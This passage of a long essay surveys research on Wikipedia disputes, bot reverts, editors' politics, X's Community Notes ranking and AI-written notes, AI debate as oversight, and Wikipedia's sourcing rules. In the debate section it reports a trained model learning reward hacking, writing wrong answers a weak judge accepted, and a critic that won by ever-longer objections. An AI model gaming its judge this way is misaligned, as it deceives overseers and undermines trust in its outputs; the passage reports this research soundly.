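The same work shows that a revert often fails to start a discussion. Many experienced editors use software to review recent changes quickly. One program, Huggle, shows suspected vandalism in a queue and lets the user reject each edit with a click. The researchers checked how often editors replied within a week when a newcomer they had reverted followed the custom and went to the talk page. Editors who had reverted by hand replied 56% of the time in 2010, while Huggle users replied 7% of the time.

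Every new account on the English Wikipedia now gets a volunteer mentor. In *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?*, Zhou, Chen and Budak (2026) studied the first questions that 34,073 newcomers sent to their mentors. About a quarter never got a reply. Replies kept only a few more people editing. Among newcomers who got one, 22% edited an article in the next two weeks, compared with an estimated 20% if nobody had answered. The benefit was larger, at 3.4 percentage points, for questions about rules and norms, which a newcomer might ask after a revert.

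### When bots revert bots

Some reverts are automatic. ClueBot NG, a program that recognises likely vandalism, was removing more than 40,000 damaging edits a month by 2012, typically within five seconds. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) examined the four times the program broke down in the first half of 2011 and found that damaging edits stayed up almost twice as long without it, although people eventually removed them.

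Other bots do routine chores, and they sometimes undo each other's work. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) counted these reverts in 13 language editions between 2001 and 2010. On the English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times over the decade, while the average human reverted other humans 3 times. Pairs of bots also reverted each other more evenly than pairs of people did, typically once a month, and some continued for years. The paper described these as "sterile" fights between bots that were designed to be helpful but whose owners had failed to coordinate.

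The researchers also gave reasons for caution. Bots make far more edits than people do, and a smaller share of bots' edits were reverts. Most of the apparent conflict was over links between language editions. Wikipedia moved those links to a central database in 2013, and the researchers believed the conflict had ended by then.

Geiger and Halfaker went further in their 2017 reply and argued that most reverts between bots had never been conflict. Many involved redirects, which are pages that send a reader from an alternative title to the article. When somebody renames an article, a bot updates its redirects. If somebody later restores the old name, another bot changes the redirects back. The text then matches an earlier version, so the edit counts as one bot reverting another, even though both bots were doing the same job and only the people disagreed about the title. Redirects and language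 links made up nearly all of the cases. Of 561,936 bot-on-bot reverts in articles, 93.9% were never reverted in return. Geiger and Halfaker estimated that at most 4% of the total, and probably about 0.5%, was genuine conflict.

Some conflicts between bots were real. In July 2016 a bot called CyberBot II, which was supposed to add archived copies to dead links, had a bug that made it delete parts of references instead. A second bot kept repairing the damage, and the two made 41 reverts in four days on an article about the foreign relations of the Central African Republic. The owner fixed the bug soon after editors complained. Another pair of bots reverted each other's link formatting from April 2010 to October 2012 before anyone noticed.

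The reply is the more convincing of the two papers. Its authors were both longtime Wikipedia editors who had worked for the foundation that runs the site, which might incline them to defend it. But they read individual cases, sorted the rest by the summaries the bots had left, and published their data so others could check it. The dispute also shows that counting reverts, including those between people, is not enough, because someone who knows the site has to work out why the text was changed back.

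### What an edit history shows

With that caution, a page's history can show which sentences people dispute, who disputes them and for how long. Yang, Costas and colleagues (2025), in *Contested Citations*, used it to find disputes over individual scientific publications. They searched more than 600,000 English articles for cases where at least two editors had added or removed the same citation three or more times within a week. When they checked a sample by hand, only a third were real disputes, mostly because of errors in the database of citation changes. After they compared the text before and after each change, 88% of a new sample were real disputes. The final set contained 2,221 disputes over 3,514 publications. Free-to-read publications were more likely to be in a dispute than paywalled ones, perhaps because more editors can check their contents.

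The details around a revert matter as much as the revert itself. As *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) explains, a bad edit that lasted a few seconds is very different from one that stayed up long enough for many people to read it. An editor who seems to have deleted a controversy may have moved it to its own article, or removed it only until someone found better sources. Editors usually explain such changes in the edit summaries and on the talk page.

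None of this is visible in the finished article. The page on the cement town would have one sentence giving its population and another saying that asthma has become more common, both in the same tone. The edit history might show that nobody has changed the first sentence in ten years, while editors have removed and restored the second thirty times, most recently last week. It might also show that one of the people removing it edits only pages about the cement company. A reader who knew this would trust the two sentences differently and might look up the source for the second.

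A language model's answer about the town could contain the same two sentences without any such history. The reader could ask the model which claims people dispute and might get a useful reply, but that reply would be more text from the model, not a record of what anyone had done.

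## Opposing editors, and algorithms meant to do their work

A page's history can show that editors fought over a sentence, but not whether the dispute improved the article. Several researchers have tried to measure that. Others have tried to get the benefits of opposition without requiring opponents to edit the same page. X (formerly Twitter) attaches fact-checking notes to posts only if people from opposing camps rate the notes as helpful. AI researchers have had language models argue opposite sides of a question before a judge.

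### Do politically mixed groups write better articles?

In *The wisdom of polarized crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019) studied the editors of Wikipedia's articles on politics, social issues and science. They found that groups with a balance of committed liberals and conservatives produced better articles than like-minded groups.

Wikipedia does not record its editors' politics, so the 2017 preprint of *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* inferred them from how much text each editor had contributed to the articles that Wikipedia files under American conservatism and American liberalism. An editor who contributed only to the conservatism articles scored close to +1, and one who contributed only to the liberalism articles scored close to −1. Someone who contributed equally to both, or hardly at all, scored about 0. A group's polarization was the variance of its members' scores. Four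 editors at −0.8, −0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 have a polarization of 0.64. Four moderates at 0 have a polarization of 0, and so do four conservatives at 0.8.

To grade the articles, the researchers used a program that Wikimedia staff had trained on grades given by editors. It sorts articles into six classes, from "stub" to "featured article", based only on their content. It picks the same class as the editors 62.9% of the time and is within one class of theirs 90.7% of the time. The preprint covered about 230,000 articles, while Nautilus' *Wikipedia and the Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* gives the number in the published version as 205,000.

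More polarized groups had higher-graded articles in all three subjects, even after the researchers accounted for an article's length, its number of edits and editors, and the editors' experience. In the preprint, a one-point rise in polarization multiplied the odds of a higher grade by about 19 for political articles and about 2 for the other two subjects. But a one-point rise is very large. It is the difference between a group whose members all have the same score and a group split evenly between the two extremes, while the variance among all editors of political articles was only 0.04. A rise of 0.04 would raise the odds of a higher grade by about 12% for political articles and 3% for the other subjects.

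Opposition may help by changing how editors argue on talk pages. The most polarized third of groups discussed a slightly narrower range of subjects than the least polarized third, but their vocabulary was 23% more varied. Their debates were longer and had fewer abusive comments, and they cited Wikipedia's policies more often, especially those on neutrality and original research. James Evans, one of the researchers, said in the University of Chicago's *Politically polarized teams produce better work, analysis of Wikipedia finds* that the result depends on having rules to appeal to, and that a community without them could become toxic. Balance also seems to matter. In a survey of editors, the most bitter conflicts involved a lone editor challenging a page that a like-minded group maintained, and these conflicts often ended in bans.

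The study has three weaknesses. First, it is correlational, as the researchers acknowledge. People who choose to work alongside opponents may be unusually good editors, and articles that are already strong may attract editors from both sides. Second, the measure of politics is rough. The researchers could compare edits with party allegiance for only 28 of the 118 editors who answered the survey, and the correlation was 0.35. Third, "quality" means roughly that an article is readable, comprehensive and well sourced, as Teplitskiy explained to Nautilus. The grading program does not check whether the article is fair or true.

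### Does revision remove slant?

In *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?*, Greenstein and Zhu (2018) measured slant in 3,918 Wikipedia articles on US politics and in expert-written Encyclopædia Britannica articles on the same topics, using the June 2012 text of both. They searched for 1,000 phrases associated with one American party or the other, such as "death tax", a Republican name for the estate tax. An article's slant is below zero if its phrases lean Democratic and above zero if they lean Republican, and its bias is the slant's distance from zero.

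Wikipedia and Britannica both leaned Democratic on average, Wikipedia more so, and Wikipedia's articles were also more biased. Much of the difference came from length. The average Wikipedia article had 4,113 words and the average Britannica article 1,778, so Wikipedia had more room for loaded phrases. Per word, Wikipedia was slightly less biased, though the difference was barely meaningful.

Wikipedia articles with more revisions were closer to neutral, but the effect was small. Doubling the number of revisions was associated with 0.01 less bias, while doubling the length was associated with 0.02 more. The average article in the sample had 1,924 revisions by 839 people, and Greenstein and Zhu concluded that even this was too few to remove its bias. The most heavily revised articles were about as neutral as Britannica's. In an earlier study, Greenstein and Zhu found that most political articles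 on Wikipedia get little attention and keep roughly their original slant.

Counting phrases has limits, because an article can avoid every loaded phrase and still leave out the facts that one side cares about most. The comparison also used a single day's text, so it did not track how articles changed, and it did not identify who revised them.

A third project, *Ideological Segregation among Online Collaborators* (Greenstein, Gu and Zhu, 2016), studied the people who contributed to articles on US politics. Digitopoly's *Wikipedia and Political Discourse* (2016) describes the sample as over 70,000 articles and two million registered accounts. Contributors tended to edit articles that slanted against their own views, and experienced contributors became less extreme over time.

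This could make the text more moderate if partisan editors toned down what they write, or if they wrote less and left more of the work to others. In the later version of the study, *Ideology and Composition Among an Online Crowd*, Greenstein, Gu and Zhu attribute 80% to 90% of the moderation to partisan editors writing less. Encounters with extreme opponents seemed to encourage both changes. The researchers cautiously advise managers to let the most partisan contributors leave, provided that more moderate ones can replace them. On a page with few editors, there may be no replacements.

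This seems to conflict with Shi and colleagues, who credit committed partisans with improving articles. Both could be right if partisans supply the material and the objections and calmer editors later settle the wording, but neither group of researchers tested this. The finding that people edit against their own views also casts some doubt on how Shi and colleagues measured editors' politics, since someone who mostly edits articles about conservatism may be there to dispute what they say.

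Opponents do not always edit the same pages, either. *Wikipedia and Westminster* (2020) found that editors of pages about British members of parliament divided along party lines, with some working mainly on Conservatives' pages and others on Labour's. *Collective wisdom in polarized groups*, which combined a computer model with experiments, found that political differences within a group could improve or damage its judgement, depending on who was connected to whom and how people on each side shared and responded to knowledge.

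There is decent evidence that articles with opposing editors tend to be fuller and that heavily revised articles tend to be more neutral. But the effects are modest and require more editors than most pages have, which is one reason to look for a substitute.

### Community Notes and the search for agreement across camps

X's Community Notes began in January 2021. Volunteers write short, sourced notes to add context to posts they think are misleading. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. X uses bridging-based ranking, which favours notes rated well by people who usually disagree with each other. If it simply averaged the ratings, whichever camp had more active raters could decide what everyone saw.

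The ranking program tries to predict every rating from four parts:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The overall mean measures how favourable ratings are in general, and the rater intercept measures how generous this rater is. The rater factor places the rater on a scale between two camps, and the note factor measures how strongly the note appeals to one end of that scale. The product of these two factors is positive when the rater and note are on the same side, which raises the prediction, and negative when they are on opposite sides, which lowers it. The note intercept is the approval that the other terms don't account for, and X shows a note if this number is high enough.

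The program estimates all the intercepts and factors together by looking for values that closely reproduce the ratings people gave. It does this without labels for which camp each person belongs to. Li and Bakker (2026) report in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that the rater factor closely follows political ideology, with negative values for the left and positive values for the right.

If only the left likes a note, the program can fit the ratings by giving the note a negative factor. If both sides like it, a factor cannot account for the ratings, because any value that raised the prediction for one side would lower it for the other, so the approval has to go into the note's intercept. The program also penalises large values, more heavily for intercepts than for factors, so it attributes ratings to politics wherever possible.

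Suppose someone posts that the cement works caused the town's asthma, and two people write notes. Note A cites the public health report that could not establish a cause. Note B accuses the company of buying off politicians. Each note gets eight "helpful" ratings and two "not helpful" ratings. For simplicity, every rater has a factor of −1 or +1 and an intercept of 0, the overall mean is 0.3, and there is no penalty.

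| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Raters at −1 | 5, of whom 4 say helpful | 8, all say helpful |
| Raters at +1 | 5, of whom 4 say helpful | 2, neither says helpful |
| Average rating | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Note factor | 0 | −0.5 |
| Note intercept | 0.5 | 0.2 |

For note A, the prediction is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 for everyone, which matches the average in each camp. For note B, the prediction is 0.3 + 0.2 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1 for the first camp and 0.3 + 0.2 + (1 × −0.5) = 0 for the second, which also matches. If X required a note intercept of 0.4, it would show note A but not note B, even though their averages are the same.

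Note B had a high average only because four times as many people from the friendly camp rated it. If five people from each camp had rated it, and each camp had voted as before, its average would have been 0.5, which would also have revealed the problem. The method is most useful when one camp is larger or more energetic than the other, which is also when stamina matters most on Wikipedia.

It does less than a talk page, though. A rater who likes most of a note but objects to one word cannot change the word, so opponents filter each other's text without improving it. A Wikipedia closer can side with a minority that has the better source, while a note's intercept depends only on how people rated it. The program will therefore keep a true note hidden if one camp refuses to accept it, and could show a false note that both camps believe. It also detects mainly one political divide, so if the cement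 works dispute is between residents and employees who don't differ much on national politics, it might not treat them as opposing camps.

### How accurate, how late and how rarely shown

Community Notes seem to be accurate, at least about COVID-19 vaccines. Allen and colleagues (2024) checked notes on that subject and found 97% entirely accurate, according to Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. Vaccine claims are relatively easy to check against published research, so the figure may not hold for notes about politicians or wars. Miller and colleagues work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind X and the Grok language models. They also cite estimates that reposts fall by 46% once a note appears, and that notes cut the spread of misleading posts by 62%.

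A note can't help people who saw the post before the note appeared. Someone has to notice the post, research it and write the note, which then effectively needs at least ten ratings before X can show it. X gathers posts flagged by users into feeds for AI note writers, and the age of the posts when they reach these feeds gives some idea of the delay. In June 2026, the median age was more than ten hours in the smallest feed, which requires the most requests from users, and about three hours in the largest.

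Most notes are never shown. Among human-written notes that had at least ten ratings or had already received a verdict, 10.4% were rated helpful and 9.0% not helpful. The other four-fifths had no verdict, so X did not show them. Li and Bakker found a somewhat higher success rate, 18%, for human notes on a set of posts that many users had flagged. Some of the hidden notes are bad or unnecessary. Others are probably accurate but cover subjects on which the camps disagree, where readers might most want a note. These figures don't show how many notes fall into each group.

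### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, outsiders have been able to run AI programs that write Community Notes on X. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) had proposed the system X adopted, in which people and AI models both write notes but only people rate them. A new AI writer must pass automatic checks on its 50 most recent notes before volunteers see any of them. After that, the number of notes it may write each day depends on how many of its notes succeed.

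Li and Bakker built one of these writers and ran it from November 2025 to January 2026. They compared the 1,614 notes it published with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X showed 13% of the AI's notes and 18% of the human ones, but the AI could not start until enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually came later and got a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. Having few ratings puts a note at a disadvantage because the penalty in the ranking program pulls every note intercept towards zero, and a note with few ratings has little evidence to offset this.

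To get around this, they looked at 663 posts and kept only the ratings from people who had rated every note on the post. The AI notes then had a slightly higher average score, 0.21 compared with 0.18, and raters more often described them as neutral and well sourced. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than human notes among centrist and left-leaning raters, but only about 1 point higher among right-leaning ones. Li and Bakker were testing their own program, and both had worked on the earlier proposal with X's staff. But they published the code and used ratings from more than 42,000 people who were not taking part in an experiment.

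By June 2026 the largest AI writer was SpaceXAI's own Community Writer. In the system Miller and colleagues describe, one program predicts which posts are likely to get a successful note. Two versions of Grok then research the post and draft notes, and other models reject drafts that raters would probably dislike. After publishing a note, the system checks its ratings every minute and may delete it after as few as three ratings if it seems likely to fail. In June, Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed, while using 22% of the volunteers' ratings. Of the posts with a successful note, 42% had no human-written note.

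Miller and colleagues see the AI notes as an addition to human work, and the number of notes shown each day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. But their figures also suggest that AI has replaced some human work. If X went from showing 100 new notes a day to 186, and Community Writer wrote 52% of the 186, everyone else would have written about 89. This calculation is rough because the 52% comes from June and the 86% from September.

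People still decide which notes appear, and that is an important protection. But the company trains its model on what raters found helpful in the past, filters drafts by predicted approval and withdraws notes that get poor early ratings. This will make the model better at writing notes that both camps like. Those notes will often be accurate, because raters value good sources, but the training does not reward accuracy that raters fail to recognise. It also rewards avoiding posts on which the camps will never agree. Nobody has yet repeated the accuracy check on the AI-written notes.

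### Debate in front of a judge

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate, in which two equally capable models argue for different answers and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. They worried that AI systems would come to know more than the people checking them. If exposing a false argument is easier than continuing to defend it, a judge who could not find the answer alone might still choose correctly between the two.

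The main experiments of 2024 gave mixed results. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped weaker judges answer questions about a passage that only the debaters could read. Kenton and colleagues found smaller and less consistent benefits across a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and coding, where the judge could see everything. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that some of the earlier gains came from debaters quoting evidence the judge lacked, not from better checking. Such quotations could still help someone reading a model's answer about Jerusalem, who has probably not read the sources either.

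*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on a more contested topic, COVID-19. The researchers recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on the disease and half sceptical, and asked them whether specific claims about it were true. In some sessions two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides, using sources. In others a single copy argued for a side chosen at random. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates but changed little with a single adviser, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Sceptics improved with both methods, and the difference between the methods was not statistically significant for them.

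*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technical subjects. About half the judges began with a false belief about the subject. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser again made no real difference. Combining several people's judgements in a weighted vote produced a larger rise, from 45.8% to 65.3%. The researchers also say the benefit carried over to related questions, but that result was far from statistically significant.

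AI judges were less reliable. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could have been due to chance. A company that replaced the human judge to save money could therefore lose much of the benefit of debate.

Both experiments with people compared debate with an adviser who had to argue for the wrong answer about half the time. Rahman and colleagues found that when this adviser wrongly contradicted people who had started with the right answer, only 49% of them kept it. A normal chatbot is meant to give the right answer, so these results do not show whether debate is better than asking a good model.

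Elasky and colleagues made a fairer comparison, using AI judges and problems in coding and logic. One model defended the answer it believed, either alone or against a critic that was free to agree. The critic helped in three of five model pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just repeating them. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

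Debate may be more valuable during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer and the answers were slightly more accurate. But the critic needed a word limit, because without one it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the answer was right, much as a persistent editor can wear down other editors on a talk page.

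All these experiments used questions with known correct answers. Many disputes on Wikipedia, such as those over due weight, have no single correct answer, and picking a winner does not produce a fair paragraph. Debaters can also mislead without saying anything false. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a judge can reach the right verdict on a claim and still pick up a slanted interpretation of the evidence.

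### Do copies of one model really disagree?

In most of these debates, both sides were the same model with different instructions, which is enough to produce arguments but may not produce much disagreement. Carro and colleagues had to tell their two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 to stick to opposing lines of reasoning, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise have drifted towards the same position in different words.

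Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, tested what happens when copies of a model discuss contested topics. They gave 25 copies different roles and starting opinions, balanced between the two sides, and had them read and answer each other for ten rounds. A separate model scored the opinion in each reply from −1 to +1. For comparison, the same 25 copies ran for ten rounds alone, seeing only their own earlier replies.

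Even when alone, the copies drifted from their instructions and lost 44% of the variance in their opinions. Discussion reduced the variety further in 98 of 108 runs. Groups became more extreme rather than compromising, and in 53 runs every copy that still had an opinion ended on the same side. The researchers tried three remedies. One removed the names from arguments, merged near-duplicates and let a copy change its opinion only if it would have done so regardless of which side's arguments came first. All three preserved more variety than doing nothing, but mostly delayed the collapse by about one round. The models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may keep to their roles better.

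Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, used newer models and got what looks like the opposite result. Groups of two or three models discussed 50 questions on political and social issues, with each model starting from the answer it had given alone. In every type of group, more than 92% of final answers matched the initial ones, but the tone changed. Strong agreement appeared in 71% to 96% of replies when the instructions were friendly and in 10% to 19% when they were hostile, so most of the visible conflict came from the instructions.

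A model's existing leanings could explain both results better than the arguments do, although neither experiment was designed to test this. Fadel and colleagues gave the copies opinions that were not the model's own, and these faded, while Qian let the models start from their own answers, which they kept.

Copies of a model also tend to miss the same things. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites a comparison of 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with about a third expected by chance. Models from the same developer shared wrong answers more often. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) found that copies in different roles made related errors, raised few new points in the second round and mostly adjusted judgements they had already made. If neither debater has information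 about the public health report on the cement town, the debate will not bring it to the judge's attention.

Mixing models from different developers is one remedy, and it produces more open disagreement. Under hostile instructions, 44% of replies in Qian's mixed pairs leaned towards disagreement, compared with 12% in pairs of copies of the same model. The effect on accuracy is much less consistent. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found no substantial gain from mixing small models. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), one mixed team solved 62% of a set of hard arithmetic problems, far more than teams of either model alone. Another mixed team solved 34%, while a team of copies of its better model solved 59%. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that different models often persuaded each other to accept the same wrong answer, and that accuracy could fall with each round.

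Mixing models may also become less useful as they improve. In a comparison of more than 350 models that Fadel and colleagues cite, the more accurate models were the most likely to share each other's mistakes. Wikipedia editors who disagree may have read different newspapers or lived in different countries. They can also object to a sentence that nobody asked them to check, whereas models in a debate are given a question and two sides.

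## Written rules on neutrality and sources, for editors and for models

Opponents can correct each other's text only if they agree on what counts as a correction. Wikipedia's three content policies set that standard. Under these policies, editors determine what reliable sources have published and how much support each view has among those sources, instead of trying to settle what is true.

Suppose an editor begins the article on homeopathy, which treats illness with extremely diluted substances, with "Homeopathy is a pseudoscience." Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires a published source even for things an editor is sure are true. Neither a patient who recovered after taking a remedy nor a doctor who has watched remedies fail can use that experience as grounds for removing or keeping the sentence. A chemist might calculate that a remedy contains none of its original ingredient and conclude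 that it cannot work, but can add that conclusion to the article only if a published source draws it, because Wikipedia bans original research.

The editors are left with the published sources, and the neutrality policy tells them how to turn those into a sentence. They should state uncontested facts directly, attribute opinions to whoever holds them, and treat a claim as an opinion if reliable sources seriously disagree about it. That gives them at least three possible wordings:

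- "Homeopathy is a pseudoscience", if reliable sources broadly agree.
- "Most scientists consider homeopathy a pseudoscience, but some researchers disagree", if a significant minority of reliable sources dissent.
- "Critics call homeopathy a pseudoscience, while supporters consider it effective", if reliable sources are evenly divided.

The choice between them depends on due weight. Editors measure a view's support in reliable sources, not among themselves or the public, so the wording should not change because millions of people buy the remedies. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, suggested a rough test in 2003. If most experts hold a view, standard reference works should confirm it. If a significant minority holds it, an editor should be able to name prominent supporters. If hardly anyone holds it, it doesn't belong in the encyclopedia even if it is true, except perhaps in an article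 about the view itself.

Wikipedia will therefore repeat the mistakes of its sources. Someone who can prove that the experts are wrong has to publish the proof elsewhere and wait for reliable sources to take it up. The policies also give editors a strong reason to argue about which sources are reliable, because the answer can determine the wording of thousands of articles.

### How editors rate sources

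Editors used to repeat the same arguments about the same newspapers, so since 2018 they have kept a public list of the conclusions. Most entries link to the discussions behind them. The list, Wikipedia's *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, has five main ratings:

| Rating | What an editor should do |
|---|---|
| Generally reliable | Use the source within its area of expertise |
| No consensus | Judge each use separately |
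| Generally unreliable | Normally avoid it, and never use it for claims about a living person |
| Deprecated | Avoid it, except for uncontroversial facts about the source itself |
| Blacklisted | Find another source, because the software blocks links to this one |

Under the list's rules as of July 2022, a source needed either two significant discussions or one uninterrupted RfC to get an entry. A discussion could count as significant if two or three people commented on the source's reliability, which is a weak basis for a rating that editors will cite for years. Deprecation requires an RfC. Wikipedia's *Reliable sources/Noticeboard/Archive 353* (2021) records an example from September 2021, in which an editor asked others to choose among four options for the site NewsBlaze, from "generally reliable" to "not reliable at all".

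Anyone with new evidence or a new argument can seek a different rating, but only a newer request for comment (RfC) can overturn an earlier one. Editors may treat repeated attempts to reopen a recent decision as disruptive. Some ratings have changed a great deal. Editors considered Fox News biased but generally reliable in 2010, withdrew that rating for its science and politics coverage in 2020, and by June 2024 rated that coverage generally unreliable.

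A rating can also apply to one subject or period. In 2024, after a two-month discussion among 120 editors, Wikipedia downgraded the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, to generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. Editors still rated it generally reliable on other subjects, including American hate groups. More than 40 Jewish organisations criticised the decision. Editors rated the technology site CNET separately for different years, and judged it generally unreliable from November 2022, when it began publishing error-filled articles written by AI.

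These ratings affect what readers see. Baigutanova and colleagues found in 2023 that after editors deprecated or blacklisted a source, the median lifespan of citations to it fell by more than two-thirds.

### When the losing side leaves

The rules can also change without anyone rewriting them. In the *American Political Science Review* in 2023, the political scientist Sverrir Steinsson argued that editors gradually gave the neutrality policy a new meaning through the way they applied it. He studied the opening sections of 63 articles on subjects that people have linked to pseudoscience, conspiracy theories or extremism, including homeopathy. For each year up to 2020, he placed a stable version of each opening on a five-step scale:

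1. The opening treats the fringe view as normal and leaves out criticism.
2. It presents an active dispute between two sides.
3. It emphasises the expertise of the mainstream side but lets the fringe side reply.
4. It makes clear that the view is fringe, for instance by citing a scientific consensus, but still gives it some space.
5. It states the mainstream view as fact and gives the fringe side no space.

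No article moved towards the first step, and the trend was clearly towards the fifth. Early versions of the homeopathy article, for example, reported what advocates and critics believed. By 2020, its first line described homeopathy as pseudoscientific.

Steinsson attributes the change to the departure of the editors who lost. The neutrality policy was vague enough for two camps to read it differently, and the camp opposed to fringe views won several important early disputes. Arbitration rulings on climate change in 2005 and pseudoscience in 2006 punished editors from both camps for misconduct, but mostly those sympathetic to fringe views. New guidelines on sources and fringe theories then strengthened the winners' position. Some of the losers kept fighting until they were banned, some left, and others adapted to the new interpretation.

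Each departure made the next dispute easier for the other camp to win. Its members could take turns reverting an opponent, who risked breaking the three-revert rule by acting alone. They also had more experienced editors in discussions about sources. In 2017, editors made the *Daily Mail* the first deprecated source, and they deprecated 38 more over the next four years. Steinsson argues that earlier attempts to ban sources had failed because the editors who later left were still there to block them.

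To check that this was happening across the encyclopedia, he followed the people who had voted in a sample of disputed decisions about fringe subjects. Those on the pro-fringe side left at a higher rate. He considers it less likely that the change came from newcomers, who have little influence until they learn the existing rules, or from the political events of 2016, which came after much of it had happened.

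The evidence that these articles changed is strong, and Steinsson published his ratings of them. His explanation is plausible but harder to check. The Signpost's *Recent research* (2023) points out that he did not release his classification of individual editors, and objects that he defined the pro-fringe camp to include people more supportive of conservatism and the other camp to include liberals. His results therefore can't show how many of the editors who left were defending homeopathy and how many were conservatives with reasonable objections to political articles. They also don't show that ordinary political articles changed similarly, since he chose articles on fringe subjects.

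Even if Steinsson is right, the process he describes does not necessarily favour the truth, because once the losing editors leave, those who remain face less opposition when they are wrong. On homeopathy, the editors who stayed had the evidence on their side. But he thinks the same process may explain how Donald Trump's critics lost influence in the Republican Party, and how illiberal governments in Europe grew stronger as unhappy citizens emigrated.

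### Do the source ratings exclude conservatives?

Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's other co-founder, helped write the neutrality policy and now thinks the community has abandoned it. He cites his draft from January 2002, under which an article should not "state, imply, or insinuate that any one side is correct". Under the current policy, how an article treats each side depends on that side's support in reliable sources. In Encyclosphere's *Nine Theses*, Sanger also calls for an end to decisions by consensus, which he considers "an institutional fiction" that hides legitimate dissent.

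According to DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, he proposes that Wikipedia abolish its "source blacklists" and allow several articles on one subject, each with a declared point of view. Abortion, for example, might have a "pro-life" article and a "pro-choice" one. Separate articles would protect minorities from being outvoted, but opponents would no longer have to agree on a shared text, and readers would have to compare the articles themselves.

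Several Republican members of Congress, including Ted Cruz, James Comer and Nancy Mace, have also attacked the source rules, complaining that editors apply a stricter standard to conservative outlets. Quillette's *AI and the Wiki Wars* gives examples. Editors may cite *The Guardian* but usually not the *Daily Mail*, and they consider the left-leaning channel MS NOW generally reliable but not Fox News's political coverage. They also accept Al Jazeera on most subjects, although it receives funding from Qatar's government. *Quillette* links the *New York Post*'s low rating to Wikipedia's ten-month delay in covering the paper's story about Hunter Biden's laptop. The magazine has an interest in the dispute, since its founder has complained that editors effectively banned it as a source too.

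There is some evidence of slant in the articles themselves. Bayer (2024), in *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, reviewed a conservative think tank's study of the emotional tone around political terms. It found a "mild to moderate" left-leaning bias, with more negative language around terms associated with the right. Tone is an imperfect measure of bias, because an article about a politician convicted of fraud will contain negative words even if it is fair.

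Defenders of the ratings reply that editors judge sources on accuracy, not politics. The neutrality policy doesn't exclude a source for bias alone. Editors have deprecated the left-wing sites Occupy Democrats and The Grayzone, and rate *The Wall Street Journal* and the conservative *Daily Telegraph* as generally reliable. DiResta adds that the rules are public and that anyone can argue for a different rating. *Quillette* partly concedes this point when it contrasts Wikipedia's public vetting with the "black box" that selects sources for Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by AI.

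A list of excluded outlets can't show whether Wikipedia's source ratings are biased. Even a fair standard would exclude more conservative outlets if they published more false stories; if they don't, the ratings are biased. To settle this, independent fact-checkers would have to measure the error rates of outlets on both sides without knowing their Wikipedia ratings, then compare the error rates with the ratings. An outsider could at least check the reasons editors gave, since the discussions are public. But if Steinsson is right about which editors left, the right to join those discussions helps a conservative editor less than it appears to.

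### Who made the rules official

Wikipedia's editions in different languages have similar core policies, but each community governs itself. The rules of the five largest editions have grown more different over time, although most edits to rules are made to the ones they share. Editions also rely on different sources. The Persian edition, for example, relies heavily on Iranian state media, much of which the English edition has deprecated.

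Jankowski, Celis Bueno and colleagues (2026), in *Templates and sovereignty*, asked how rules gained their official status. They chose three prominent rules from each of the Arabic, Dutch, English, French and Spanish editions and collected 8,040 edits made to them between 2005 and 2023. They looked for when an editor labelled the page as a policy, a guideline or a proposal, or challenged such a label.

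For ten of the fifteen rules, only 32 people took part in these changes, and most just edited the page or added the label. The Spanish edition sometimes held votes. About 70 people voted on its deletion rule and 38 on its rule about reliable sources. English editors relied more on discussion. Their guideline on reliable sources went through repeated reversals, several discussions and a survey of 40 people, and the dispute ended shortly after Wales changed the label himself. Editors had settled the status of eleven of the fifteen rules by 2011, when the community was much smaller.

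Jankowski and colleagues conclude that small groups determined consensus instead of reflecting it. This may be a little harsh, since a label that survived for fifteen years has at least tacit support. But rules are harder to challenge once they are official, and newcomers tend to treat them as settled. The sample was also small and deliberately chosen, and it cannot show how many editors agreed without commenting.

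### Rules for models

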